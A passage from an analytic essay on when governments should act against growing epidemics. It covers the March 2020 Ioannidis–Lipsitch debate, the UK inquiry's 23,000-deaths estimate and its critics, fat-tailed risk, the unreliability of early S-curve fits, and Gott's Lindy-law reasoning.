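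The best time to intervene can be different for measures that burden the whole population, such as stay-at-home orders. Like school closures, these impose about the same burden however many people are infected, so there is a reason to wait while there are few infections to prevent. In an example where the burden is very large, Pugliese Carratelli and colleagues find that the government should introduce the measures gradually as infections rise if R is moderate. If R is high, some restrictions are worthwhile even when very few people are infected. The high-R result fits the lockdown model, where R is 3 and the restrictions burden everyone.

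Uncertainty about R can be a reason to do more. In *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty* (2026), a planner who is unsure of the parameters is willing to pay more for each unit of intervention to keep R from rising above 1 than one who knows them. This result concerns how much to intervene rather than when to start. But a government that has to act before it can learn more may need stronger measures because it is uncertain, even if the same uncertainty would have been a reason to wait had waiting done little harm.

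For the official with ten cases, waiting is therefore most valuable if R could still turn out to be below 1, because a week of tracing could then prevent an unnecessary closure. The farm model's wait of just under three doublings would be 11 to 12 days in this outbreak, but that figure depends on the model's assumptions, including an initial two-in-three chance that the outbreak fades out and a vaccine that costs nearly as much as the loss it prevents. The model also deals with herds of animals, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that withholding treatment from people raises ethical problems.

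## What did Covid-19 show about waiting for better data?

In the models in the previous section, waiting is better when a government still has a lot to learn. In March 2020 governments didn't know how many people had Covid-19 or how many of them would die, and two prominent epidemiologists disagreed about whether that was a reason to wait.

### The exchange of March 2020

On 17 March 2020, John Ioannidis of Stanford University warned in *A fiasco in the making?* (Ioannidis, 2020) that governments were taking drastic measures without reliable data. So few people had been tested, he wrote, that countries might be missing infections by a factor of three or of 300. Doctors had completely tested only one closed population, the people aboard the cruise ship Diamond Princess, where seven of about 700 infected people had died. Most passengers were elderly, so he adjusted the fatality rate for the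 ages of the US population and got 0.125%. Because this estimate relied on only seven deaths, he considered anything from 0.05% to 1% reasonable.

If the fatality rate were 0.05%, Ioannidis wrote, the virus would be less deadly than seasonal flu, and locking down the world might be "totally irrational". He compared such a lockdown to an elephant jumping off a cliff to escape a house cat.

Ioannidis's argument would have had some force even if the fatality rate had been higher, because nobody knew whether the measures worked. Closing schools could backfire if children spent more time with their grandparents. If restrictions slowed the virus only modestly, hospitals might stay overwhelmed for longer. Months of lockdown could also lead to financial crisis, unrest or even war. Ioannidis wanted governments to test random samples of the population repeatedly to learn how many people had the virus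 and how fast it was spreading. He accepted that short lockdowns might be bearable, so his case is strongest against restrictions with no end date.

Marc Lipsitch of Harvard replied the next day in *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19* (2020). He agreed that the data were poor but thought they were good enough to act on. His best point was that the two big unknowns, the number of infections and the risk that an infection becomes severe, largely cancel out when predicting the load on hospitals. Suppose a city has 100 patients in intensive care. They may come from 2,000 infections of which 5% became critical, or from 20,000 of which 0.5% did. In both cases the hospitals have 100 patients today and will have 200 after the next doubling. This kind of growth had already overwhelmed hospitals in Wuhan and northern Italy.

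The unknowns don't cancel completely, because an epidemic that has already infected most people will soon stop. Lipsitch also addressed this, noting that with an R of about 2, the virus would keep spreading until nearly half the population was immune. In countries with good testing, true infections were perhaps double the number observed, so no country was close to that level.

Lipsitch also explained why governments couldn't wait for hospitals to fill up. A newly infected person takes about three weeks to become critically ill. If infections double every four days, they grow 38-fold in that time, so a government that acts when its intensive care units are full will face far more patients whatever it does.

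A week earlier, Lipsitch had said that every place in the United States either had found a lot of cases or hadn't looked for them, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) press conference with Marc Lipsitch* (2020). He therefore wanted places that hadn't looked to assume the worst. That would be a bad rule for most diseases, but the WHO declared a pandemic that same day. The Harvard Gazette's *Public urged to ramp up social distancing, increase coronavirus tests* (2020) reported that Lipsitch also recognized that acting early could do harm. He called the decision to close schools "agonizing" because many children rely on school lunches and their parents have to work.

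The fatality rate affected how much a country should sacrifice. If half of all Americans caught the virus, a fatality rate of 0.05% would mean about 80,000 deaths, and a rate of 1% would mean 1.65 million. Even the lower figure exceeds the 22,000 to 55,000 flu deaths that Ioannidis gave for that season, because a new virus can infect many more people.

The uncertainty about the fatality rate mattered much less for when to act. The top of Ioannidis's range is 20 times the bottom, but an epidemic that doubles every four days grows 20-fold in about 17 days. A government that planned to act at a certain number of expected deaths would therefore reach that number only two and a half weeks later if the lowest rate was right instead of the highest.

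### What later data showed

The fatality rate in England turned out to be near the top of the range. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 1.00% of infections were fatal at the start of the first wave and 0.79% by the end. In London, where people are younger, the rate started at 0.63%. A rate of 0.05% is impossible for England, because the first wave alone killed about 0.086% of the population.

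Ioannidis had also worked through a scenario in which 1% of Americans caught the virus and 0.3% of them died. The resulting 10,000 deaths would hardly have stood out from an ordinary flu season. England's first wave killed nearly 30 times as large a share of its population, even with a lockdown. The scenario was an illustration rather than a forecast, but he gave no reason why the virus would stop after infecting 1% of people. By December 2020, it had infected about 8% to 22% of people in England, depending on the region.

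Ioannidis was right that the data were bad, but they understated the epidemic. On 11 March, British officials had records of just 16 hospital patients who hadn't caught the virus through travel. Ten days later there were 2,156 Covid-19 patients in hospital. Neil Ferguson, who led the modelling team at Imperial College London, analysed these figures for the UK's public inquiry in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023). Even if cases had doubled every three days, 16 patients would have become only about 160, so the earlier count must have missed more than 90% of patients. By his account, the epidemic was about two weeks further along than it had seemed.

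Better data therefore made waiting look worse. Ferguson believes the discovery of so many missed cases was a key reason the government moved faster from 13 March.

The surveys that Ioannidis wanted would have taken too long. Ferguson's team got its first antibody data in late April and results from a random sample in July. By late April, infections would have doubled about ten times since Ioannidis's article, a 1,000-fold increase, if nobody had done anything and there had been enough people to infect.

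In the meantime, Ferguson and his colleague John Edmunds used a shortcut. If 1% of infected people die, each death implies about 100 infections two weeks earlier. They assumed that the epidemic had grown tenfold since then, so each death implied about 1,000 infections by the day it occurred. On 10 March the government's advisers estimated from this that the UK had 5,000 to 10,000 cases. Ferguson now thinks that was much too low, because many deaths had also gone unnoticed. The method is crude, but an error in the fatality rate doesn't make it useless. If the true rate had been 0.3%, the estimate would have been too low by a factor of about three, or roughly a week of growth.

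The advisers did wait for better data to some extent. Ferguson (2023) says in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* that the huge cost of suppressing the virus may have made them want more certainty first. He adds that nobody formally compared the harms of overreacting and underreacting. Waiting may still have been reasonable for some of that time, and such a comparison could have shown whether it was.

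### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The British government advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. Earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

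The 23,000 comes from a model by Knock and colleagues, a more detailed version of the SIR model with separate groups for different ages, care home residents and patients at each stage of hospital treatment. The transmission rate followed a straight line between one policy change and the next. For each of England's seven health regions, Knock and colleagues chose the parameters that best reproduced the deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys. They estimated that R was 2.8 at first and about 0.7 in the middle of the lockdown. Then they ran the model again with the lockdown a week earlier or later.

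| Start of lockdown | Deaths by 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | – |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

Knock and colleagues also simulated different end dates for the lockdown. Keeping it for two more weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by 2 December, little more than a third of the number that starting it a week earlier would have prevented by July. A government willing to accept a fixed number of weeks of restrictions should therefore use them early.

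The estimate of 23,000 lives saved covers only the first wave. A smaller first wave would have left fewer people immune, so the second could have been larger unless the government had also introduced its autumn measures earlier.

### Why the estimate is not larger

Ferguson and the inquiry estimate that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths by 48%, or a factor of about 1.9, which is surprisingly little for such a fast epidemic. Ferguson puts the doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days, so infections would have grown by a factor of 3.2 to 3.7 in a week. If deaths had fallen by the same factor, the earlier lockdown would have prevented about 33,000 to 36,000 of them.

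Ferguson says the 48% cut in deaths covers the period up to the end of November 2020, and explains that the autumn wave would have grown slightly faster after a milder spring wave. But Knock and colleagues' published figures count deaths only up to 1 July and already show a cut of just 47%, so the autumn wave can't be the reason the cut is so small.

Another possibility is that the epidemic had already slowed in the week before lockdown. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) found that confirmed cases in England grew by about 21% a day at first, grew by 6% a day once the voluntary measures took effect, and fell by about 4% a day after the lockdown took effect. At 6% a day, cases grow by a factor of only 1.5 in a week. Bringing forward only the lockdown, and not the voluntary measures, would therefore have helped much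 less than the original doubling time suggests.

This is not a good explanation, because Knock and colleagues moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures a week earlier. Ferguson confirmed this to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics regulator, according to its *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. Moving both removes a week of the early, fast growth.

Arnold and colleagues also moved both, and their result is close to what simple exponential growth implies. They estimated that cases would have fallen by 74%, a factor of 3.9, and that there would have been about 34,000 fewer deaths, assuming deaths fell in proportion to confirmed cases.

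Knock and colleagues simulated care homes separately, which may explain much of the gap. Infections in care homes kept rising during the lockdown, because staff can't care for residents from a distance and an outbreak inside a home was very hard to stop. Care home residents made up about 28% of the deaths. If an earlier lockdown had prevented none of these deaths but had cut the others by a factor of 3.2 to 3.7, the total would have been about 23,000 to 25,000, close to the model's 25,600. This calculation is rough and its assumption is extreme, since an earlier lockdown would surely have kept the virus out of some homes. Still, it shows how early action can reduce a harm by less than the doubling time suggests if control doesn't work everywhere.

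The gap also isn't statistically large. At the favourable end of the model's range, an earlier lockdown would have cut deaths by a factor of 3.1, to 15,900.

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman made a similar estimate for the United States in 2020. According to Arnold and colleagues, they found that acting one week earlier would have prevented 57% of reported infections and 54% of reported deaths by 3 May, and acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89% of both. Acting one week earlier would have divided reported deaths by about 2.2, and acting another week earlier would have divided the remainder by about 4.2. Faster growth in the earlier of the two weeks would produce this pattern.

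### Objections to the estimate

The executive summary of the inquiry's report stated that modelling had "established" how many fewer people would have died. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that this overstated the certainty and risked misleading the public, though it didn't question the inquiry's conclusions. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary replied that "established" was too definitive, but that the finding about the lockdown's timing rested on all the evidence the inquiry had heard.

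The regulator's point about which measures moved matters more for judging the government. In the model, the government asks people to keep their distance around 9 March and locks down on 16 March. By 9 March the UK had reported only 319 cases. In the inquiry's view, it was clear by 13 March that the true number was several times higher than previously estimated. A lockdown on 16 March would therefore have been much easier to justify at the time than restrictions on 9 March. But the estimate of 23,000 fewer deaths depends on both, and moving only the lockdown would probably have saved fewer people.

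Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, think the problem lies in the model itself, not just the wording. Johnston (2026) reports their main objections in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They say the model relies on assumptions nobody can test, such as how people would have reacted to earlier restrictions, and mixes the effects of the law with those of voluntary caution. They also say it was a scenario exercise and not a peer-reviewed journal study.

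The last objection is wrong, since Knock and colleagues published their study in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2021. The one about voluntary caution is right, so the estimate can't show what the legal lockdown achieved by itself. It's also true that nobody can rerun March 2020, but that applies equally to any claim that an earlier lockdown would have made no difference. Researchers can at least compare models with different assumptions. In all the models discussed here, acting a week earlier would have saved many lives, although the estimates of how many differ.

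### Did infections fall before the lockdown?

The most serious challenge comes from Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) explain why a fall in cases after a lockdown is weak evidence that the lockdown worked, though people often treat it as proof. Governments lock down only when cases are rising, and every wave eventually falls, so cases would rise before a lockdown and fall afterward even if lockdowns did nothing.

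To estimate when infections peaked, Wood and colleagues worked backwards from deaths. People who died of Covid-19 typically died about 23 days after infection, but the delay varied a lot. They therefore looked for a smooth curve of daily infections that, given realistic delays, would produce the observed deaths. In England, the curve peaked before the lockdown. Wood and colleagues also reran an earlier version of the model by Knock and colleagues, correcting some of its rates and letting R change more flexibly. Infections again peaked before the lockdown, with R already below 1.

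The exact date is uncertain. A smooth curve can make a sudden drop look like a gradual decline that started earlier, and if the typical delay were a few days shorter, the peak would be a few days later. Hospital data are more immediate, because patients entered hospital about nine days after infection on average. Ferguson reports that hospitals in England diagnosed 2,836 new patients in the week from 16 March and 9,117 in the next. These people mostly caught the virus between about 7 and 20 March, so infections were probably still growing fast in the middle of the month. They could have begun to fall a few days before the lockdown, but a much earlier fall is unlikely.

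If Wood and colleagues are right, voluntary caution and government advice were enough to stop the growth in infections, and the legal lockdown was less necessary than it seemed. Delay was still harmful, because infections multiplied until people changed their behaviour. If they had done so a week earlier, many fewer would have died.

But a government can't simply make voluntary caution start earlier. People may stay at home because they have seen crowded hospitals on the news, and they will see fewer such reports when an epidemic is small. A government that wants people to act before they are frightened has to persuade or compel them.

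Sweden relied mostly on voluntary measures. It banned gatherings of more than 50 people and moved secondary schools online, but left most businesses open. According to Ferguson, Swedes reduced their contacts almost as much as people in neighbouring Denmark, which had many mandatory rules. But R took longer to fall below 1 in Sweden and didn't fall as far. Brazil had no national lockdown either, and its epidemic wasn't under control until the autumn. Ferguson thinks nobody will ever know whether a more voluntary approach would have worked in Britain.

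Voluntary caution also makes it harder to extrapolate an exponential. Wood and colleagues complain that Imperial College projected about 35,000 first-wave deaths for a policy like Sweden's, when about 6,000 people died. Ferguson rejects this kind of criticism because it compares Sweden with the wrong scenario. The higher figure was for measures that fail to bring R below 1, and Sweden's succeeded. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but someone reading the projections in March 2020 couldn't have known which scenario would apply to Sweden. The Imperial team's best-known report, published on 16 March, didn't model spontaneous changes in behaviour because nobody had a validated way to do so.

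### What the restrictions cost

Researchers have found it much harder to measure the harm from restrictions than to count deaths from Covid-19. Wood and colleagues argue that the economic shock of 2020, the largest in Britain for 300 years, will shorten lives. After the financial crisis of 2008, life expectancy in poorer areas fell behind that in richer ones. Wood and colleagues put the loss at 9 to 12 million years of life for the current UK population, and see no reason why a larger shock should do less damage. Using early Imperial College models, they estimate restrictions could have prevented the loss of only about 3 million years.

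This comparison is a reason to doubt that lockdowns only traded money for lives. But it holds only if the 2008 crisis and the response to it caused the whole loss, and if the 2020 shock will have the same effect. It also doesn't separate the effect of restrictions from that of the pandemic. People who are afraid of a virus avoid even open restaurants. Life expectancy at 65 fell by 0.6 to 0.7 years between the start of 2020 and 2024, which Wood and colleagues count as a loss of about 10 million years, but that fall could also have several causes.

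The decision about when to lock down depends more on the harm added by starting sooner than on the total harm from lockdowns. Arnold and colleagues estimate that acting a week earlier would have cut England's time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35, because there would have been fewer infections to bring down. On this estimate, acting early would have reduced both deaths and restrictions. Ferguson argues that a government that acts earlier can also use somewhat milder measures without more people dying, as long as R falls below 1.

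These savings depend on the lockdown being necessary at some point. If voluntary caution would have been enough, starting a lockdown earlier would only have added to its cost. Most people would still not have been immune after a short lockdown, so the government would have needed a way to control the virus until a vaccine arrived.

### Failed forecasts and fat tails

By June 2020 many forecasts had been badly wrong, and critics saw this as a reason not to act on them. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) lists several examples. New York was told it might need 140,000 hospital beds, but it had 18,569 Covid-19 patients in hospital on 10 April, when the number in intensive care was starting to fall. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died.

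Some of the forecasts may have failed because people stayed at home in response to them, which wouldn't show that the alarm was unjustified. This defence is weaker for Georgia, where the forecast was about lifting restrictions. People there may have remained cautious anyway, as they did in Britain, where contacts were slow to return to normal after the rules were relaxed.

Ioannidis and colleagues also point out that small errors in an exponential model become large ones, a problem that better data can reduce but never remove. Over 30 days, an epidemic grows 141-fold if it doubles every 4.2 days and 276-fold if it doubles every 3.7. Half a day's difference in doubling time therefore nearly doubles the forecast. Even in early June, when the first wave was fading, forecasts from eight models ranged from 2,419 to 11,190 US deaths for a single week about three weeks ahead.

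The risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb drew nearly the opposite conclusion from this kind of uncertainty. Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 major epidemics and found that their death tolls had a *fat tail*, meaning that extremely large tolls are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. According to Ioannidis and colleagues, Cirillo and Taleb argued that people should therefore take doomsday predictions about contagious diseases seriously.

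A single best guess is less useful when the distribution of possible deaths has a fat tail. Suppose the probability that an epidemic kills more than x people is proportional to 1/x, so that a death toll ten times as high is a tenth as likely to be exceeded. Epidemics that kill between 10 million and 100 million people then add as much to the expected number of deaths as those that kill between 1,000 and 10,000. A planner who prepares only for a typical epidemic ignores most of the expected harm. In this situation, a bad forecast isn't a good reason to wait, because the true death toll can be vastly higher than the forecast but can't fall below zero.

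Ioannidis and colleagues object that the 72 epidemics are the most famous in history. There must have been tens of millions of unrecorded outbreaks that killed a couple of people. This is a strong objection for the official with ten cases. If only one outbreak in 100,000 becomes a major epidemic, the official has to divide the expected harm by 100,000 before deciding whether to close the schools. The objection is much weaker for the governments of March 2020, because Covid-19 was already a pandemic. They needed to know how bad major epidemics get, and the famous ones are a reasonable sample for that, though the record probably leaves out some of the less deadly ones.

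The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ioannidis and colleagues accept that "better-safe-than-sorry responses are legitimate" until scientists have learned how common and how deadly a new disease is. They mainly want governments to drop extreme forecasts once solid evidence contradicts them. The fat-tail argument gives no reason to keep believing a forecast after that.

### When acting could also be catastrophic

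The argument for precaution is easiest to accept when the worst result of acting is wasted money. Ioannidis denied that this was true of lockdowns. In his March article, he wrote that if they lasted for months or years, billions of lives might eventually be at stake. If that risk is real, acting and waiting both have a fat tail of possible losses, and the rule "avoid the extreme loss" doesn't favor either one.

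Suppose (the figures are invented) that an uncontrolled epidemic has a 1% chance of killing 10 million people, and that a year of lockdown would prevent this but has a 0.1% chance of causing a social collapse that kills 100 million. The expected number of deaths is 100,000 either way. If the chance of collapse were 0.2%, the lockdown would cause twice as many expected deaths as the epidemic. Choosing between them requires estimating two small probabilities, which is even harder than ordinary forecasting. It doesn't help much that no such collapse followed the lockdowns of 2020, because with a 0.1% risk, a collapse would almost certainly not have happened anyway.

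It is easier to judge how quickly each danger grows. If the risk of collapse is proportional to the length of the lockdown, a two-week closure carries 1/26 of the risk of a year-long one, or about 4,000 expected deaths. In the same two weeks, an epidemic that doubles every four days grows elevenfold, and nobody can undo those infections. The fat-tail argument therefore supports a short closure while scientists learn more, even if it can't justify a year-long one. Ioannidis himself found something close to this bearable.

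The same reasoning doesn't help with actions that can cause a catastrophe on the first day, such as the nuclear strike on Cuba that a commenter asked Quiggin about. A short strike would have been no safer than a long one, so the possibility of an extreme loss from waiting couldn't have justified a strike without some estimate of how likely that loss was.

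## Can the data show when exponential growth will end?

Ioannidis's scenario of 10,000 American deaths assumed that the virus would stop spreading after infecting 1% of the population. In March 2020, nobody could have refuted that assumption from the case counts alone, because an epidemic that will stop at 1% looks almost the same at first as one that will reach 50%.

### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

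The logistic curve has the formula

y(t) = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time of the inflection point. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic curve by this exponential gives

1/(1 + e^(k(t − t₀))) = 1 − y/L

At 10% of its ceiling, a logistic curve is only 10% below the matching exponential, and at 50% of its ceiling it is 50% below. Getting from 10% to 50% takes (ln 9)/k, where k is the early growth rate, or about 3.2 early doubling times.

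If the official's outbreak has a ceiling of 2,000, it reaches 10% of that on day 18 and 50% around day 30. On day 18 it adds about 31 cases, compared with 39 if growth were purely exponential. Chance alone typically moves a daily count of that size up or down by about six. If the official doesn't know the true growth rate, a slightly slower exponential could also explain the shortfall.

Early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling. When there are 100 cases, a ceiling of 2,000 slows growth by 5% and a ceiling of 20,000 slows it by 0.5%. Telling these apart requires measuring the growth rate to within a few per cent.

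Real growth may not follow a logistic curve, which makes the problem worse. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) give the example of an S-curve that grows at its full rate until it reaches half its ceiling and then slows down. Before that point, even infinitely many perfect measurements would contain no information about the ceiling. They also simulated two outbreaks in populations where 90% of people belonged to one large group. Most of that group was immune in the first outbreak, while in the second none of its members were immune but they took ten days to become infectious. The two case curves matched until about day 18 and then diverged sharply.

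### How uncertain fitted ceilings are

Crozier (2020), in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, took points from an S-curve, added random errors, and recalculated the best-fitting S-curve as more points arrived. The fit was still wrong with more than 40 points, when growth had already become roughly linear. It was right only once the data began to level off. Real data would be harder to fit, because it may not follow an S-curve as these points did.

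Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the uncertainty using about 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the uncertainty in the ceiling is below 20%, with 90% confidence. It shrinks as the data cover more of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) applies their tables to US oil production by traditional methods. The data there cover 85% of the fitted curve, and the resulting uncertainty is 2.8%, with 95% confidence.

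This is less helpful for deciding whether to act early, because the data must reach the inflection point to cover half the curve, and the official's outbreak reaches it at 1,000 cases. It's also hard to tell when the data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, applies the rule to half of the *fitted* curve. But Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Early data can therefore seem to cover half the curve when they cover a tenth of it, and the 20% figure would then be far too optimistic.

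Modis, who had fitted more than 15,000 S-curves by then, also warns that fits are generally biased toward a low ceiling. The fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, a point he repeats in *Forecasting* (2020). To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replies that this was within the expected error, which is fair, but it was in the direction he had tried to correct.

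This bias makes waiting look safer than it is, because an official who trusts an early fit will tend to believe the outbreak is about to slow. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower limit on the true ceiling, though this is only a rule of thumb.

### Turning points in epidemics

In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a version of the SIR model with a lockdown to Spain's active Covid-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks after the lockdown began. The curve was already bending, but the fit gave a 26% chance that the measures would make cases peak and a 74% chance that they would only slow the growth.

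Cases peaked around 18 April. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, since events with a 26% chance happen quite often. Spain also closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, which the forecast didn't account for.

The bend in the curve was weak evidence that growth would end, because a lockdown that lowers R bends the curve even if R stays above 1. If R falls from 3 to 0.8, cases will soon decline, but if it falls only to 1.2, they will keep growing exponentially at a slower rate. Growth slows at first either way, and an official who sees this might wrongly conclude that no further measures are necessary.

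Even after the peak, the end was hard to predict. Using data up to 9 May, Castro and colleagues estimated when Spain would have fewer than 1,000 active cases. The plausible dates covered about three months, centred on the end of October.

Castro and colleagues argue that better data wouldn't solve the problem. They generated error-free data from their own model, with a lockdown too weak to stop the epidemic, and fitted only the growing phase. The possible future paths still varied widely. However, the fit gave a 97% chance that the lockdown would fail, as it did in the simulation. Good data may therefore help a lot in predicting whether growth will stop, even if they can't show how large the epidemic will get. This was a single simulated epidemic, and the researchers knew they were fitting the right model, so officials facing a real epidemic shouldn't expect to do as well.

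It takes time to recognise a turning point. In the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, researchers could have detected the turning points 5 to 10 days afterwards, according to *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*. The second wave's turning point was on 24 May. The estimated final total for both waves was 223 cases using data up to 25 May and 271 using data up to 29 May, and it stayed close to 249 from 2 June. The first wave had also levelled off before cases began to rise again in late April, so even a real plateau didn't mean the outbreak was over.

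A ten-day delay is much less harmful when deciding whether to lift restrictions than when deciding whether to impose them. If cases are already falling, the city stays closed ten days longer than necessary. An official who waits to impose restrictions until the data show a turning point may let the outbreak grow to its ceiling.

### What the mechanism can reveal

People who understand why something grows can sometimes work out its limit without fitting a curve. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) sets the ceiling for electric cars at the total number of cars and uses the data to estimate only the speed and timing of adoption. This avoids having to estimate the ceiling, the parameter that early data determine worst. But it assumes that electric cars will eventually replace all the others, which early data can't confirm.

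For an epidemic, the corresponding limit is the number of people still susceptible. In the simplest models, infections start to fall once a share 1 − 1/R of the population is immune, which is 33% if R is 1.5 and 67% if R is 3. So even if the official knows only that R is between 1.5 and 3, immunity wouldn't stop an uncontrolled outbreak in a city of a million until several hundred thousand people had been infected. Growth may still stop much earlier if people change their behaviour, as they did in Britain.

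Knowing the season can help too. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that in Brazil's Zika outbreaks of 2015 and 2016, estimates of the final size stabilized only after the data extended slightly past the turning point. But the mosquitoes that spread Zika become scarce in Brazil from May, so researchers could infer that the turning point would probably come before then. The closer their assumed turning point was to the real one, the closer their estimate of the final size was to the estimate from the full data.

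Sandberg and colleagues tested whether knowing the growth rate helps in estimating the ceiling of a logistic curve. They took five noisy measurements from the early part of a curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 without the growth rate and 1.04 with it, but the estimates varied more with it. The researchers had also treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely before seeing any data, so an estimate that ignored the data would have averaged exactly 1. The test is therefore weak evidence that knowing the growth rate helps.

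Physics and money can also limit a trend. The airspeed record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* points out that an engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit around that speed, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for something faster.

A rough estimate of such a limit can be good enough. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a trend requires spending that starts at $1 billion a year, doubles every year, and can't exceed $100 billion a year. The trend can continue for log₂(100), or about 6.6, years. Doubling the limit to $200 billion would add only one year. For the same reason, hiring four times as many contact tracers gained only eight days.

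The limit has to apply to the whole trend, though, not just to one technology. Airspeed records kept rising for decades because jets replaced propellers when propellers reached their limit. A forecast of the record based on the top speed of a propeller plane would have been far too low, even if that speed had been calculated correctly.

Even when the mechanism is fully understood, the outcome can depend heavily on chance. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* examines outbreaks with R below 1, which are certain to fade out. When R is between about 0.41 and 1, the standard deviation of the final size is larger than its average, even if the forecaster knows every parameter exactly.

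### Lindy's law

If nobody understands a trend well enough to estimate its limit, Astral Codex Ten recommends using Lindy's law and expecting the trend to last about as long again as it already has. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a version of this in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), assuming that we are observing at a random moment.

Suppose a trend has lasted x years and will last T years in total. If the present is equally likely to be any moment in its life, x/T is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend will end within y more years if T is less than x + y, or in other words if x/T is greater than x/(x + y). The probability of this is

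1 − x/(x + y) = y/(x + y)

A trend that has lasted seven years has a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of ending within the next two. Astral Codex Ten gives this figure for AI progress, counting from 2019. Counting from 2017 would lower it to 18%, so the estimate depends on when one thinks the trend began.

Setting y equal to x gives a probability of one half, so the median remaining life is x. The mean is infinite. To calculate it, one adds up the chance of surviving to each future moment, x/(x + y). Over the next Y years, this comes to

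x·ln(1 + Y/x)

which grows without limit as Y increases. For the seven-year trend, it is 35 years if one counts only the next thousand years, and 83 if one counts the next million. The mean therefore depends on extremely long lifetimes that nobody has any evidence about.

People often state Lindy's law as a claim about the average, which can be misleading. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) explains that the mean and median remaining life can't both always equal the present age, x. If the mean does, the chance of surviving y more years is (x/(x + y))², and the seven-year trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years. If the median does, the chance is 22%.

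Gott tested the rule on 44 New York plays that were running when the paper came out. According to Ord, 42 had closed by 2016, all within the rule's 95% range. Gott reports in *Space Longevity* that a similar test on 313 world leaders had a success rate of 94.55%, with one case undecided. But the 95% range is so wide that it's easy to be right. It runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it, so a seven-year trend could last anywhere from about nine more weeks to 273 more years.

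Ord also shows that estimates can be well calibrated and still be poor. If we predicted, at a random moment in each person's life, that they would live as long again as they already had, about half the predictions would be too low and half too high. But the predictions for newborns and 90-year-olds would be absurd.

### Is the present a random moment?

In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) argues that Gott's reasoning works only for someone who doesn't yet know how old the thing is. Suppose outbreaks of some disease always last exactly ten weeks. An official who arrives at a random moment has an even chance of arriving in the first half. Once the official learns that the outbreak is seven weeks old, they know it has three weeks left, and it no longer matters that they arrived at random. In general, the estimate should depend on how long such outbreaks usually last,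 leaving out those that ended before reaching the current outbreak's age.

To make the point, Caves offered Gott bets on six dogs, all more than ten years old. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves was willing to bet $1,000 on each that it wouldn't, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole sample. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

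Another problem with applying the rule to alarming trends is that people usually ask how long an outbreak will last when it has just become large enough to worry them, which isn't a random moment in its course.

Lindy's law doesn't have to assume that we observe a trend at a random moment. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. The longer the trend lasts, the more likely that chance is to be low. Ord shows that if every value up to some maximum is equally plausible at first, the result approaches Gott's formula.

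But the law fails if the chance of ending rises exponentially, as the chance of death does in old age. This can happen with exponential growth, because it uses up people, money or materials exponentially. An outbreak that has infected 40% of a city has lasted longer than one that has infected 1%, but it is much closer to its end.

The philosopher Bradley Monton changed his mind about Gott's argument. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, called it self-refuting. By January 2005 Monton thought it was "mostly right" for someone with no other information, and Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defended its central idea. Caves also accepts the rule if one can't identify any relevant time scale. Outbreaks rarely meet that condition, because officials usually know something about incubation periods, seasons or similar diseases.

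### The chance of reaching a dangerous level

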